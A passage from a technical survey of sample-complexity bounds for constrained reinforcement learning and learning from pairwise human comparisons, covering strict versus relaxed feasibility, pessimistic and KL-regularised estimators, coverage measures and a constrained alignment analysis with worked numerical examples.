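These factors look enormous partly because of the units. With H = 10, the total constraint reward can be as large as 10, so a slack of 0.1 is only 1% of the scale. Dividing all totals by H puts them between 0 and 1, and the relaxed rate becomes SAH/ε² and the strict rate SAH/(ε²ρ²). Both rates then depend on H in the same way, and the ratio of strict to relaxed is 1/ρ². The extra H² in the strict bound therefore applies when the slack stays fixed as the horizon grows, whereas the ratio stays the same if the slack grows in proportion to the horizon.

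### Why strict feasibility needs more samples

The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and solves the constrained problem in the estimated model. Before solving the problem, it moves the constraint threshold in a direction that depends on the kind of feasibility required.

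For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm lowers the constraint threshold by 3ε/8 so that the true optimal policy still satisfies the constraint in the estimated model, despite estimation errors. The algorithm therefore finds a policy whose reward in that model is about as high as the true optimum's. The estimates of total reward and total constraint value need to be accurate only to order ε. Estimating a total to accuracy α takes about H³/α² samples for each state-action pair, so relaxed feasibility takes about H³/ε² samples per pair.

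For strict feasibility, the algorithm raises the threshold by some Δ, so that a policy that passes in the estimated model also passes in the real one. Raising it excludes good policies and can cost up to 2λ⋆Δ in value. By the same kind of argument as for the bound on the multiplier in the alignment problem, λ⋆ is at most about 2H/ρ. To keep the loss below ε, Δ can be no larger than about ερ/(4H). The estimated constraint total has to be at least this accurate, because otherwise the margin would not cover the errors. Setting α = Δ gives

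H³/Δ² = 16H⁵/(ε²ρ²).

The multiplier turns an error in the constraint total into a loss of target reward. If the learner is allowed to violate the constraint by up to ε, it can absorb the error as a violation and keep the target reward.

Setting Δ requires the slack, ρ. To find it, Vaswani and colleagues estimate the best achievable constraint total with increasing accuracy, stopping once the estimate's distance from the threshold is at least nine times the current error. This gives ρ to within 20% and takes about H³/ρ² samples for each state-action pair, far fewer than the main step takes when ε is small.

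The algorithm returns a random mixture of policies. For relaxed feasibility, the number of policies in the mixture grows as H⁴/ε⁴. With a single step and ε = 0.1, the constants in the proof allow about 52 million. The policies all come from the same samples, so their number does not affect the sample complexity, but storing that many language models would be impossible in practice.

### The lower bound

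Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the idea with a choice between two options. For a single step, the risky option has a target reward of 1 and a constraint reward of b − ρ, while the safe option has a target reward of 0 and a constraint reward of b + ρ. The best policy picks each option half the time and has a value of 0.5.

Suppose the learner underestimates the constraint reward of the safe option by 0.02 and gets everything else right. To meet the constraint according to its own estimates, it has to pick the safe option with probability ρ/(2ρ − 0.02), where ρ is the slack. With a slack of 0.5, this probability is 51.0% and the learner loses 0.010 in value. With a slack of 0.1, it is 55.6% and the loss is 0.056, more than five times as large. Reducing the loss to 0.010 again requires an estimate about five times as accurate, which takes about 25 times as many samples.

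The full proof builds SA + 1 nearly identical problems. The learner can move from the starting state to any of S + 1 chambers, each with two branches. The safe branch gives no target reward and exceeds the threshold by ρ. The risky branch gives a target reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it, but its constraint total falls short of the threshold by an amount comparable to ρ. In the base problem, the process stays slightly longer in one chamber than in the others. Each of the other SA problems adds an action in one of the other chambers that makes the process stay even longer.

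The average lengths of stay differ by amounts of order ερ/H. Without a constraint, a learner could ignore these differences, because they change the total reward by much less than ε. But a longer stay also raises the constraint total of the risky branch, so the policy can take that branch more often, which raises the best achievable value by about ε. A strictly feasible learner that must be within ε of the optimum therefore has to find out which problem it faces by checking all SA combinations of chamber and action. Each check takes about H³ divided by (ερ/H)² samples. A learner that may violate the constraint by ε can skip these checks and take a known risky branch slightly too often.

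This bound describes the hardest problem with a given slack, and other problems with the same slack can be much easier. If the slack in the two-option case stays at 0.1 but the risky option's constraint reward drops to b − 1, the best policy picks that option only 9% of the time. An error of 0.02 in the safe option's constraint reward then lowers the target reward by 0.017, compared with 0.056 before, because the multiplier is 0.91 instead of 5. Small slack requires many samples when a small change in the constraint reward allows a large change in the target reward. A developer who knows only that the slack is small therefore cannot conclude that strict feasibility will take many samples.

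### Later results

Most learners lack a simulator that can start from any state. In online learning, the learner can't choose where an episode starts and reaches only the states that its actions lead to. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) obtains the same rates for this setting, SAH³/ε² and SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²), where H is now the length of an episode. The lower bound for the simulator also applies here, because a simulator can generate whole episodes. An online algorithm that beat the bound could therefore be run on a simulator and beat it there too, which is impossible.

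The same reasoning applies to a fixed dataset of recorded episodes, since a simulator could have generated them. An offline learner also can't sample states and actions missing from its data. Latham and Moharrami cite several offline guarantees for constrained problems with observed rewards, including one for linear-programming methods that need only partial coverage.

The factor of 1/ρ² also appears when the objective is the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound for strict feasibility of order SA(B + H)/(ε²ρ²) for algorithms that sample in a balanced way, where B and H are structural parameters of the process. Some of the hard problems used in the proof all have exactly the same slack, so knowing the slack in advance would not help a learner.

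With several constraints, the slack ρ is the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy all of them. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) uses this definition and bounds the largest multiplier by a constant times H/ρ. The slack can be small even when each constraint is easy to satisfy on its own. If one policy beats the first threshold by 0.5 and another beats the second by 0.5, but no policy beats both by more than 0.1, the slack is at most 0.1. According to the paper, the slack is hard to estimate in practice, but any positive lower bound on it can be used instead, though this requires more samples.

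The bounds for discounted, online and average-reward problems grow in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) analyses relaxed and strict feasibility for problems that are linear in known features, a setting closer to the linear reward models used in alignment theory.

### What does not carry over to comparisons

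The learner in these theorems knows the rewards and must learn the transitions. When a language model responds to a single prompt, the developer knows the transitions exactly, because the next state is the text so far plus one more token, but must learn the rewards. The factors H³ and H⁵ therefore reflect the samples needed to learn transitions that the developer already knows. Transitions are unknown only in longer dialogues, where the user's replies are unpredictable.

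The factor SA is no more useful, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses, too many to sample individually. Any workable method has to assume that similar responses have similar rewards, and its sample complexity depends on that assumption and on how well the data cover the responses that matter. Observed rewards also have a zero point, which comparisons don't provide.

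Vaswani and colleagues remark that learning the rewards is easier than learning the transitions and does not change the leading terms of their bounds. This holds for a learner that observes the rewards directly, so it does not show that rewards can be learned from few comparisons.

The slack ρ has this effect even without transitions, as the two-option case shows. Suppose a developer knows the constraint reward of the risky response, which fixes the zero point, and learns about the safe response only by asking people which of the two is safer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the safe response with probability σ(2ρ). If its constraint reward were lower by an error e, the probability would be σ(2ρ − e). An error of e = 0.1 reduces value by 0.056 when the slack is 0.5, and an error of e = 0.02 has the same effect when the slack is 0.1. The resulting change in probability equals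 one standard error after about 500 comparisons in the first case and about 10,000 in the second.

A KL penalty doesn't remove this loss. If the reference policy picks each response half the time, the penalty is flat at that point, so a small shift towards the safe response still loses target reward one for one. The calculation covers only two responses and strict feasibility, and is not a general lower bound for comparisons. But it suggests that a developer who tolerates no violation will need more comparisons when the slack is small, at least in problems where the multiplier is large.

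## How many comparisons suffice without constraints

Working out how many comparisons a constraint adds requires knowing how many the same problem needs without it. The unconstrained problem has a single unknown reward r and no threshold, so comparisons alone are enough to find the best policy.

The number of comparisons needed depends on how one measures the error. The unregularised error is the shortfall in average reward, E_π[r]. The regularised error is the shortfall in E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. A bound on one error is not a bound on the other. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines both.

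### A confidence set from a fixed dataset

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse learning from a fixed dataset of n comparisons. The reward is linear, r = θ·φ(x,y), with d known features. For comparison i, let z_i be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The data covariance Σ is the average of z_i z_iᵀ over the dataset. For a direction w in feature space, wᵀΣw is large if the compared responses often differ along w, and zero if they never do.

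The fitted θ̂ maximises the likelihood, and its accuracy depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. The second derivative of the average negative log-likelihood is the average of σ′(θ·z_i) z_i z_iᵀ, where

σ′(t) = 1/(2 + e^t + e^(−t)).

Let R be the reward range, the largest difference between any two rewards. Then σ′ is never below s = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), and the curvature is at least sΣ. The random choices of the annotators also tilt the likelihood at the true θ, by an amount of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) on the matching scale. The distance from θ to θ̂ is at most about the tilt divided by the curvature, so with probability at least 1 − δ

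√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ (C/s) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The values of θ that satisfy this inequality form a confidence ellipsoid around θ̂, which is narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and long in the others. Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ so that the ellipsoid stays finite in directions without data. For a policy whose average feature vector is w, the uncertainty about its average reward is the right-hand side of the inequality times U(π) = √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w). If only 1% of the comparisons bear on the direction of w, U² is 100 times as large as if all of them did.

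Comparisons determine only differences, so the analysis also lets the learner subtract a fixed vector from w. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and can make U much smaller. For example, if a feature equals 1 for every response, compared responses never differ in it, and U is infinite unless the subtraction removes it.

Annotators often rank K responses at once. To train InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, its developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that this also works, with the same form of bound, except that n counts rankings instead of pairs. Fitting the whole ranking directly is more accurate when n is large, although the bound they prove for it has an extra factor of K⁴ in the squared error, which they think is an artefact of the proof.

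### Why pessimism needs less coverage

The obvious next step is to choose the policy with the highest fitted reward. This greedy choice can fail however large the dataset is. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with one prompt, four responses and, in effect, two features. The first feature lowers the reward by 1 and the second raises it by 0.1:

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
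|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | −0.9 | n − 1, all with response 2 |
| 2 | first only | −1.0 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | neither | 0 | one, with response 2 |
| 4 | second only | 0.1 | none |

Only the single comparison of responses 2 and 3 gives information about the first feature, so more comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do not help. The annotator prefers the worse response, 2, with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When that happens, the fitted reward makes the first feature look valuable, and the greedy policy picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 in reward.

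A pessimistic learner scores each policy by its lowest average reward over the confidence set. If the set contains the true θ, this score Ĵ(π) never exceeds the true value J(π). Responses 1 and 2 therefore score at most −0.9 and −1, and response 3, whose features are all zero, scores 0. Nobody compared response 4, but the comparisons of responses 1 and 2 help estimate the reward weight of its only feature. The uncertainty about response 4 therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and with enough data the learner picks that response.

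The general proof splits the loss of the pessimistic policy π̂ into three differences:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic score, and the last is at most zero because a policy's pessimistic score never exceeds its true value. This leaves only the uncertainty about the optimal policy π⋆, so a pessimistic learner needs data that cover only that policy. A greedy learner's bound still includes the last bracket, its overestimate of the policy it chooses, so it needs data that cover every policy it might choose.

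On the order of U(π⋆)² · (d + log(1/δ))/(s²ε²) comparisons then suffice. Zhu and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least order U(π⋆)² · d/ε² comparisons in the worst case. The two bounds agree except for the factor 1/s², which grows like e^(2R). The hard problems used to prove the lower bound have rewards close to zero, so the bound does not show whether that factor is necessary.

This error is unregularised and measured against the policy that always gives the best response. The confidence set is impractical to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers already use, partly substitutes for the confidence set because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

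### The faster rate under a KL penalty

The penalty does more than that if it counts as part of the objective. Setting λ = 0 in the Lagrangian from the constrained problem gives the regularised loss exactly:

loss = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆).

Write Δ = r̂ − r for the error in the fitted reward. The policy π̂ is proportional to π⋆ · exp(Δ/β). When Δ is small compared with β, expanding the exponential gives

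loss ≈ Var(Δ)/(2β),

where the variance is over responses from π⋆, averaged over prompts. The loss is quadratic in the reward error because π⋆ sits at the top of a smooth hill, where a small step sideways costs almost no height. A prompt-dependent offset in Δ has no variance and costs nothing.

In the example where an answer has reward 1, a refusal has reward 0 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy answers 88% of the time. If the learner overestimates the reward gap by 0.2, the learned policy answers 92% of the time and the loss is 0.0034. Halving the error to 0.1 reduces the loss nearly fourfold, to 0.0009.

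A set of n comparisons determines the reward to within about √(d/n), so the loss is about d/(βn), and reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of d/(βε) comparisons. Without the penalty, the hardest case is two responses whose rewards differ by about 1/√n. That difference is too small to identify the better response reliably from the data, and choosing the worse one loses the whole difference, so the loss shrinks only like 1/√n.

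Earlier analyses of the regularised objective had still arrived at 1/ε², because they bounded the reward error directly and made no use of the curvature. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved the faster rate for comparisons, together with a lower bound of order

min(d/(βε), d/ε²)

that applies to every algorithm, including those that choose their own comparisons. (Here and below, d stands for the size of the class of possible rewards. For linear rewards it is the number of features, up to logarithms.)

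The fast rate applies to the sum of reward and penalty, not to either separately. In the example, errors of 0.1 and 0.2 change the average reward by 0.019 and 0.036, roughly in proportion to the error. A constraint limits this kind of average, which does not include the penalty, so the fast rate is not guaranteed to hold under a constraint.

### Covering one policy instead of all of them

Zhao, Ye and colleagues bound the loss by the average of Δ²/β under a policy π_f that is optimal for some reward between r and r̂. Because that reward isn't known in advance, they require the reference policy's data to be informative about the reward of every response. Their coefficient D² is the largest ratio of two candidate rewards' squared disagreement on any single response to their average squared disagreement under the reference policy, after allowing for a prompt-dependent offset. For linear rewards,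 a well-chosen sampling policy can bring D² down to order d.

A cruder definition of coverage requires a bound on the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every policy π and every response. For language models, this bound is too large to be useful. There are 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so the reference policy must give at least one of them a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less, and a policy that always gives this response has a ratio of at least 10⁴⁷. The requirement is weaker if it applies only to policies within a certain KL distance of the reference policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove a fast rate under this weaker condition, but the coverage ratio then multiplies the number of comparisons.

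Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, need coverage of the optimal policy only. Their method fits the reward, subtracts a margin at least as large as the likely error at each response, and computes the regularised optimum for the lowered reward. With high probability Δ is then never positive. Let π_γ be the optimal policy for the reward r + γΔ, with γ between 0 and 1, and let G(γ) be the average of Δ² under it. Differentiating gives

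G′(γ) = (1/β) · (E[Δ³] − E[Δ²]E[Δ]),

with the averages taken under π_γ. The bracket is the covariance of Δ² and Δ. For a variable that is never positive, a higher value means a smaller square, so the covariance cannot be positive. In other words, moving from the true reward towards the pessimistic one takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. G is therefore largest at γ = 0, where π_γ is π⋆, and

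loss ≤ (1/β) · E_π⋆[Δ²].

For comparisons and rewards between 0 and 1, this gives a requirement of order D⋆²d/(βε), where D⋆² averages the coverage coefficient over responses from π⋆ instead of taking its value at the worst response. The lower bound for small ε is of order C*d/(βε), where C* is the largest ratio π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Some dependence on coverage is therefore unavoidable, but neither D⋆² nor C* bounds the other in general.

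Ji and colleagues close this gap when there are S prompts and A responses and rewards are observed. Their refined analysis of the same pessimistic method improves the earlier bound by a factor of SA in the worst case. They also explain why the number of responses matters. When the penalty is strong, the optimal policy gives every response some probability, so each misjudged response adds loss. When the penalty is weak, about a third of the responses are equally good in the hardest problems.

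*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* obtains the 1/ε rate from comparisons without pessimism. But Ji and colleagues note that its upper bound contains an extra factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Changing the penalty can remove the coverage term. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that order d/(βε) comparisons suffice with a plain greedy fit for penalties with stronger curvature, and they prove a matching lower bound. One such penalty is the χ² divergence, which averages (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. The coverage term disappears because these penalties keep both the optimal and the learned policy close to the reference policy. The learner needs less data partly because the target is less ambitious, so the smaller count does not mean a better model. Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence also gives a 1/ε rate with coverage of the optimal policy alone,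 according to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026).

Simulations by Zhao, Ji and colleagues agree with the theory. On two-response problems, the regularised loss falls roughly as 1/n. With a KL penalty, the loss is larger when the reference policy covers the optimum poorly, while with the χ² penalty, coverage makes little difference. These are small synthetic problems built to match the theorems, so they test the mathematics but provide little evidence about language models.

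### When the slower rate returns

Halving β doubles the fast-rate count d/(βε), while the slow-rate count d/ε² does not depend on β. The two are equal at ε = β. Ignoring constants and coverage, with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the fast rate requires 1,000d comparisons instead of 10,000d. With β = 0.001 and the same ε, the fast formula gives 100,000d, so the smaller slow-rate count of 10,000d applies.

The quadratic approximation holds only when Δ is small compared with β. Suppose β is 0.01, one response is better than the other by 0.05, and the learner estimates that it is worse by 0.05. The learned policy then gives the wrong response 99% of the time and loses 0.049, nearly the full 0.05 it would lose without a penalty.

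In the setting of Ji and colleagues, the 1/n rate begins at about n = SAC*/β² samples, where the error is about β. That is 100 · SAC* samples at β = 0.1 and 10,000 · SAC* at β = 0.01, so a developer who uses a weak penalty (a small β) may never collect enough data to reach this rate.

A weaker penalty can increase the number of comparisons needed through C* as well as through the factor 1/β. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can give a response up to e^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does, so C* can grow exponentially in 1/β.

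### Choosing what to compare

A learner that collects comparisons as it trains can be optimistic and try uncertain responses, which a pessimistic learner avoids because a fixed dataset will never reveal more about them. The optimistic learner picks the policy that would be best under the most favourable reward in the confidence set. Either that policy is good or the new comparisons show that its reward was overestimated. In the four-response case, the learner would test response 2 against response 3 again, and a few dozen answers would correct for the unlucky one.

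Zhu and colleagues point out that their confidence set supports a related strategy of comparing the two responses whose feature difference z has the largest zᵀΣ⁻¹z. This selects the most informative comparison, regardless of which response seems better.

The KL penalty also speeds up online learning when rewards are observed. Ji and colleagues cite a bound of order min(A log²T/β, √(AT)) on the total loss over T rounds with A responses. The average loss per round therefore falls almost as fast as 1/T once T is large, compared with 1/√T without the penalty.

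Deliberate exploration may not even be needed if the reference policy covers the responses well. The algorithm of Zhao, Ye and colleagues works in two batches:

1. Collect comparisons of responses from the reference policy until the fitted reward is within about β of the truth everywhere. This takes order e^R · dD²/β² comparisons.
2. Compute the regularised optimum for that reward, collect order e^R · d/(βε) comparisons of its responses, and refit the reward to both batches.

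After the first batch, every policy π_f in the error bound gives each response at most e⁴ (about 55) times as often as the intermediate policy does. The second batch therefore covers the relevant responses up to a constant, and the term that depends on ε no longer includes D². With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each batch needs about 10,000 comparisons times the common factor e^R · d. If D² also multiplied the second batch's term, that batch would need about a million times the common factor.

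This method combines fixed and online data, since the first batch can be an existing dataset from the reference policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues contrast it with earlier hybrid algorithms, which need on the order of A rounds of collection when there are A responses. For small ε, the size of the second batch matches their lower bound in its dependence on d, β and ε, but not on e^R. Changing the policy only once is also practical, because annotators don't have to wait for the model to update after every few answers.

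### How coverage improves from round to round

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study the still simpler practice of sampling each batch from the latest policy. They train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. They define C(ρ) as the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy within parameter distance ρ of it. C(0) is 1, and C(ρ) is at most e^(2ρ).

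A made-up calculation shows how this helps. Suppose that n comparisons from a policy at distance ρ give a new policy at distance √(C(ρ)/n), and take C(ρ) = e^(2ρ). Start at ρ = 3 and collect 1,000 comparisons per round:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage C | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 1.1 | 0.033 |

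Collecting the first 3,000 comparisons at once with the starting policy would leave a distance of 0.37, about eleven times the distance after round 3.

Kim and colleagues prove that learning from fixed data has this disadvantage. In the worst case, any learner that sees only n comparisons from the starting policy has an error of at least order √(C/n) in the policy's parameters, or C/n in KL divergence once n is large. They report that on-policy training takes a total of order C · log(1/ε) comparisons.

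That logarithmic rate cannot hold for arbitrarily small ε with batches of fixed size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard error of an estimated reward gap after n comparisons is at least about 2/√n, whichever policy wrote the responses. Estimating one gap to within 0.01 therefore takes about 40,000 comparisons. The lower bound of Zhao, Ye and colleagues, which grows like 1/ε, also applies to on-policy learners. The table shows the same limit, since round 4 brings almost no improvement. On-policy sampling quickly fixes poor coverage, and after that the noise in people's answers determines how many more comparisons are needed.

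Kim and colleagues also propose a hybrid sampler that uses a design computed before training to choose comparisons that inform every feature direction. They prove that it converges in two rounds, regardless of the starting policy's coverage. In their experiments on practical alignment tasks, on-policy DPO outperforms DPO on fixed data and improves steadily from round to round.

### Large reward ranges

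The factor e^R arises because a comparison gives less information about a reward gap t as the gap grows. This information is σ′(t), which is 0.25 when the responses are equally good and 0.0025 when the gap is 6, so estimating a gap of 6 takes about 100 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap of 0. A gap of 10 takes about 5,500 times as many.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that exponential dependence on R makes existing guarantees nearly meaningless for language models. For many pairs of responses, nearly everyone prefers the same one, which implies a large R under the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers had conjectured that the exponential factor might be unavoidable. The paper refutes the conjecture for online learning with an algorithm, SE-POPO, whose sample complexity has no exponential dependence on R. It also argues that the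 exponential factor comes from a real weakness in earlier algorithms, not just from loose proofs.

A learner can plausibly avoid the exponential factor by choosing its comparisons well. Suppose two good responses differ by 0.1 in reward and both are about 6 better than a poor one. Ranking the good responses by comparing each with the poor one takes roughly 400 times as many comparisons as comparing them with each other. A learner that chooses its pairs can avoid comparisons with poor responses, but one with a fixed dataset has to use the pairs it has, and the online result does not show that it can avoid the exponential factor.

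### The bounds side by side

The counts below omit constants and logarithms, and the rows with 1/(βε) apply when ε is small compared with β. U, D⋆², D² and C* are the different coverage measures described above.

| Setting | Main assumption | Sample counted | Enough | Necessary in the worst case | Error measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, pessimistic (Zhu and colleagues) | Linear reward, data cover the optimal policy | Comparisons | e^(2R) · U²d/ε² | U²d/ε² | Unregularised objective |
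| Fixed data, pessimistic, KL penalty (Zhao, Ji and colleagues) | Rewards between 0 and 1, data cover the optimal policy | Comparisons | D⋆²d/(βε) | C*d/(βε) | Regularised objective |
| Fixed data, greedy, χ² penalty (Zhao, Ji and colleagues) | Rewards between 0 and 1, no coverage condition | Comparisons | d/(βε) | d/(βε) | Regularised objective, with the χ² penalty |
| Fixed data, pessimistic, KL penalty (Ji and colleagues) | S prompts, A responses, data cover the optimal policy | Observed rewards | SAC*/(βε), or SAC*/ε² if ε is above β | The same | Regularised objective |
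| Two batches, KL penalty (Zhao, Ye and colleagues) | Reference policy's data inform every response's reward | Comparisons | e^R · d · (D²/β² + 1/(βε)) | d/(βε) | Regularised objective |

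## Learning a constrained policy from a fixed set of comparisons

When a policy's rewards come from a limited number of comparisons, the policy can earn less target reward than it should, or it can violate the constraint. Take one prompt with a safer and a riskier response, which the reference policy gives equally often. The developer wants the average constraint reward to be at least 0.15 higher than the reference policy's. If the constraint rewards of the two responses differ by D, a policy that gives the safer one with probability p improves on the reference policy by (p − 1/2)·D. The smallest p that complies is therefore

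p = 1/2 + 0.15/D.

The policy must choose the safer response 80% of the time if the difference is 0.50, and 83.3% of the time if it is 0.45. A developer who estimates 0.50 when the true difference is 0.45 gets an improvement of 0.135 and misses the requirement by 0.015.

Latham and Moharrami work out how such errors affect the learned policy when the developer has a fixed dataset of N response pairs, each judged on both criteria. In their March 2026 abstract, they claimed the first finite-sample guarantees for this problem, which hold for a stated number of comparisons and not only in the limit. In the September 2026 version, they dropped the claim and credited *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* with earlier bounds. They instead presented as new the limits on the multiplier that a developer can compute from the data, the guarantees for the policy that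 the algorithm actually returns, and the explicit rates for the optimisation.

### What the analysis assumes

The reference policy generates both responses in each pair independently and can produce every possible response. Both rewards are linear in the same d known features. The feature vectors have length at most 1 and the reward parameter vectors have length at most B, so every reward lies between −B and B.

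The comparisons must also be informative in every feature direction. Let s be the average squared difference between the two responses' features in the direction where they differ least. The theorem requires s > 0, and its bounds loosen as s shrinks. A reference policy that can produce every response may still produce some of them so rarely that s is tiny.

Some policy must exceed the threshold b by a slack ρ > 0. This is often easy to satisfy for safety constraints because, as *Stepwise Alignment* points out, a policy that refuses anything doubtful usually meets the condition. To confirm it from the data, the developer can pick the response with the highest fitted constraint reward for each prompt, average these rewards, subtract the possible estimation error, and check whether the result still exceeds b.

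The last assumption is that the developer can compute averages over prompts and responses exactly. This is realistic for a fixed list of prompts with a few candidate responses each. If the prompts are sampled from a larger population, the guarantee covers only the sample, and extending it to the population requires a separate analysis.

Linearity matters only for the first step, which bounds the errors in the fitted rewards. Latham and Moharrami warn that this bound does not automatically apply to a reward model whose whole network was trained on the comparisons. The later steps work with any fitted rewards, given a bound on their errors.

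### From reward errors to policy errors

Suppose that the fitted rewards r̂1 and r̂2 are off by at most ε1 and ε2 for every response. The learned policy π̂ is π_λ computed with the fitted rewards, and λ is the value at which π̂ just meets the threshold according to r̂2. (If the policy with λ = 0 already meets it, the learner returns that one.)

The fitted average constraint reward of π̂ is b, and its true average is at most ε2 lower, so π̂ violates the constraint by at most ε2.

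For the objective, recall that π̂ maximises the Lagrangian with the fitted rewards, and that any other policy π falls short of this maximum by β · KL(π ‖ π̂). Apply this to the true constrained optimum π⋆, and write e = r1 − r̂1 for the error in the target reward. Rearranging gives

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = [E_π⋆[e] − E_π̂[e] − β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂)] + λ(E_π̂[r̂2] − E_π⋆[r̂2]),

where V is the average target reward minus the KL penalty.

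The last term contains the constraint error. The fitted score of π̂ is b, and the fitted score of the optimum π⋆ is at least b − ε2 because π⋆ meets the true constraint. The term is therefore at most λε2.

The square bracket contains the target error. If π⋆ and π̂ are a KL distance K apart, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between their averages of e to ε1√(2K). The bracket is then at most

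ε1√(2K) − βK.

This expression is largest at K = ε1²/(2β²), where it equals ε1²/(2β). Latham and Moharrami reach the same figure by another route. The bracket also cannot exceed 2ε1, since e lies between −ε1 and ε1. With Λ as an upper bound on the multiplier, the result is

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ min(2ε1, ε1²/(2β)) + Λε2.

The target error is squared for the same reason as in the fast rate without constraints. Among the policies that just meet the threshold, value is almost flat near the best one. The constraint error is not squared, because it moves the threshold, and each extra unit of constraint reward there lowers value by λ⋆ units.

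The example with the safer and the riskier response is an extreme case. As long as the constraint binds, it alone determines p, so an error in the target reward does not change p.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

If a violation of ε2 is unacceptable, the developer can require the fitted score to be at least b + ε2. Any policy that passes this stricter test has a true score of at least b. In the derivation above, the fitted score of π̂ rises from b to b + ε2, while that of π⋆ may still be as low as b − ε2. The last term therefore grows from λε2 to 2λε2.

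Latham and Moharrami find the multiplier λ for the raised threshold by bisection, which works because the fitted constraint score never falls as λ rises. The algorithm starts with an interval from 0 to an upper limit on λ and computes the score at the midpoint. If the score meets the raised threshold, the midpoint becomes the new upper end, and otherwise it becomes the new lower end. The algorithm returns the upper end, which always meets the threshold. Ten steps make the interval about a thousand times shorter without using any more human judgments.

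The same derivation covers a lowered threshold, although the paper states the result only for thresholds left alone or raised. With the threshold at b − ε2, the fitted score of π̂ is no higher than that of π⋆ can be at its lowest, and the multiplier term vanishes. Write A for the target part, min(2ε1, ε1²/(2β)):

| Threshold for the fitted score | True violation at most | Loss of value at most |
|---|---|---|
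| b − ε2 | 2ε2 | A |
| b | ε2 | A + Λε2 |
| b + ε2 | 0 | A + 2Λε2 |

Vaswani and colleagues found the same pattern for learners that observe rewards directly.

In a numerical version of the example, the constraint rewards are D/2 and −D/2, so that the reference policy scores 0 and the threshold is 0.15. The riskier response has a target reward of 1, the safer one has a target reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The learner estimates D = 0.50 with a known error bound of 0.05, so ε2 is 0.025. The plain policy gives the safer response 80% of the time. The conservative policy uses a threshold of 0.175 and gives the safer response 85% of the time.

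| True difference D | Safer response needed | Plain policy: constraint reward | Plain policy: value lost | Conservative policy: constraint reward | Conservative policy: value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 83.3% | 0.135 | −0.038 | 0.158 | 0.019 |
| 0.50 | 80.0% | 0.150 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.058 |
| 0.55 | 77.3% | 0.165 | 0.031 | 0.193 | 0.089 |

In the first row, the plain policy gains value by violating the constraint. The conservative policy complies in all three cases. Its multiplier is 2.35, so the bound on its loss is 2 × 2.35 × 0.025, or 0.117. The worst actual loss is 0.089, in the last row. Of this, 0.058 would remain even if the estimate were correct, and the rest arises because the safer response is even safer than estimated.

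The multiplier's upper limit is looser. For the original threshold, dividing the available value by the slack of 0.10 gives a limit of 10, whereas the true multiplier is 2.28. Planning a dataset with the limit instead of the true value would increase the number of comparisons nineteenfold. After training, though, the developer can put the multiplier that the algorithm returned into the bound.

With too little data, every policy might fail the raised threshold, in which case the algorithm stops and reports that it could not certify a policy. This cannot happen if the slack is greater than 2ε2. In the example the slack is 0.10, so the conservative method is guaranteed to return a policy only if ε2 is below 0.05.

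### The number of comparisons

With the reward range and the coverage written out, the error bound for the fitted rewards is

ε1, ε2 ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/(Ns)), with γ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)),

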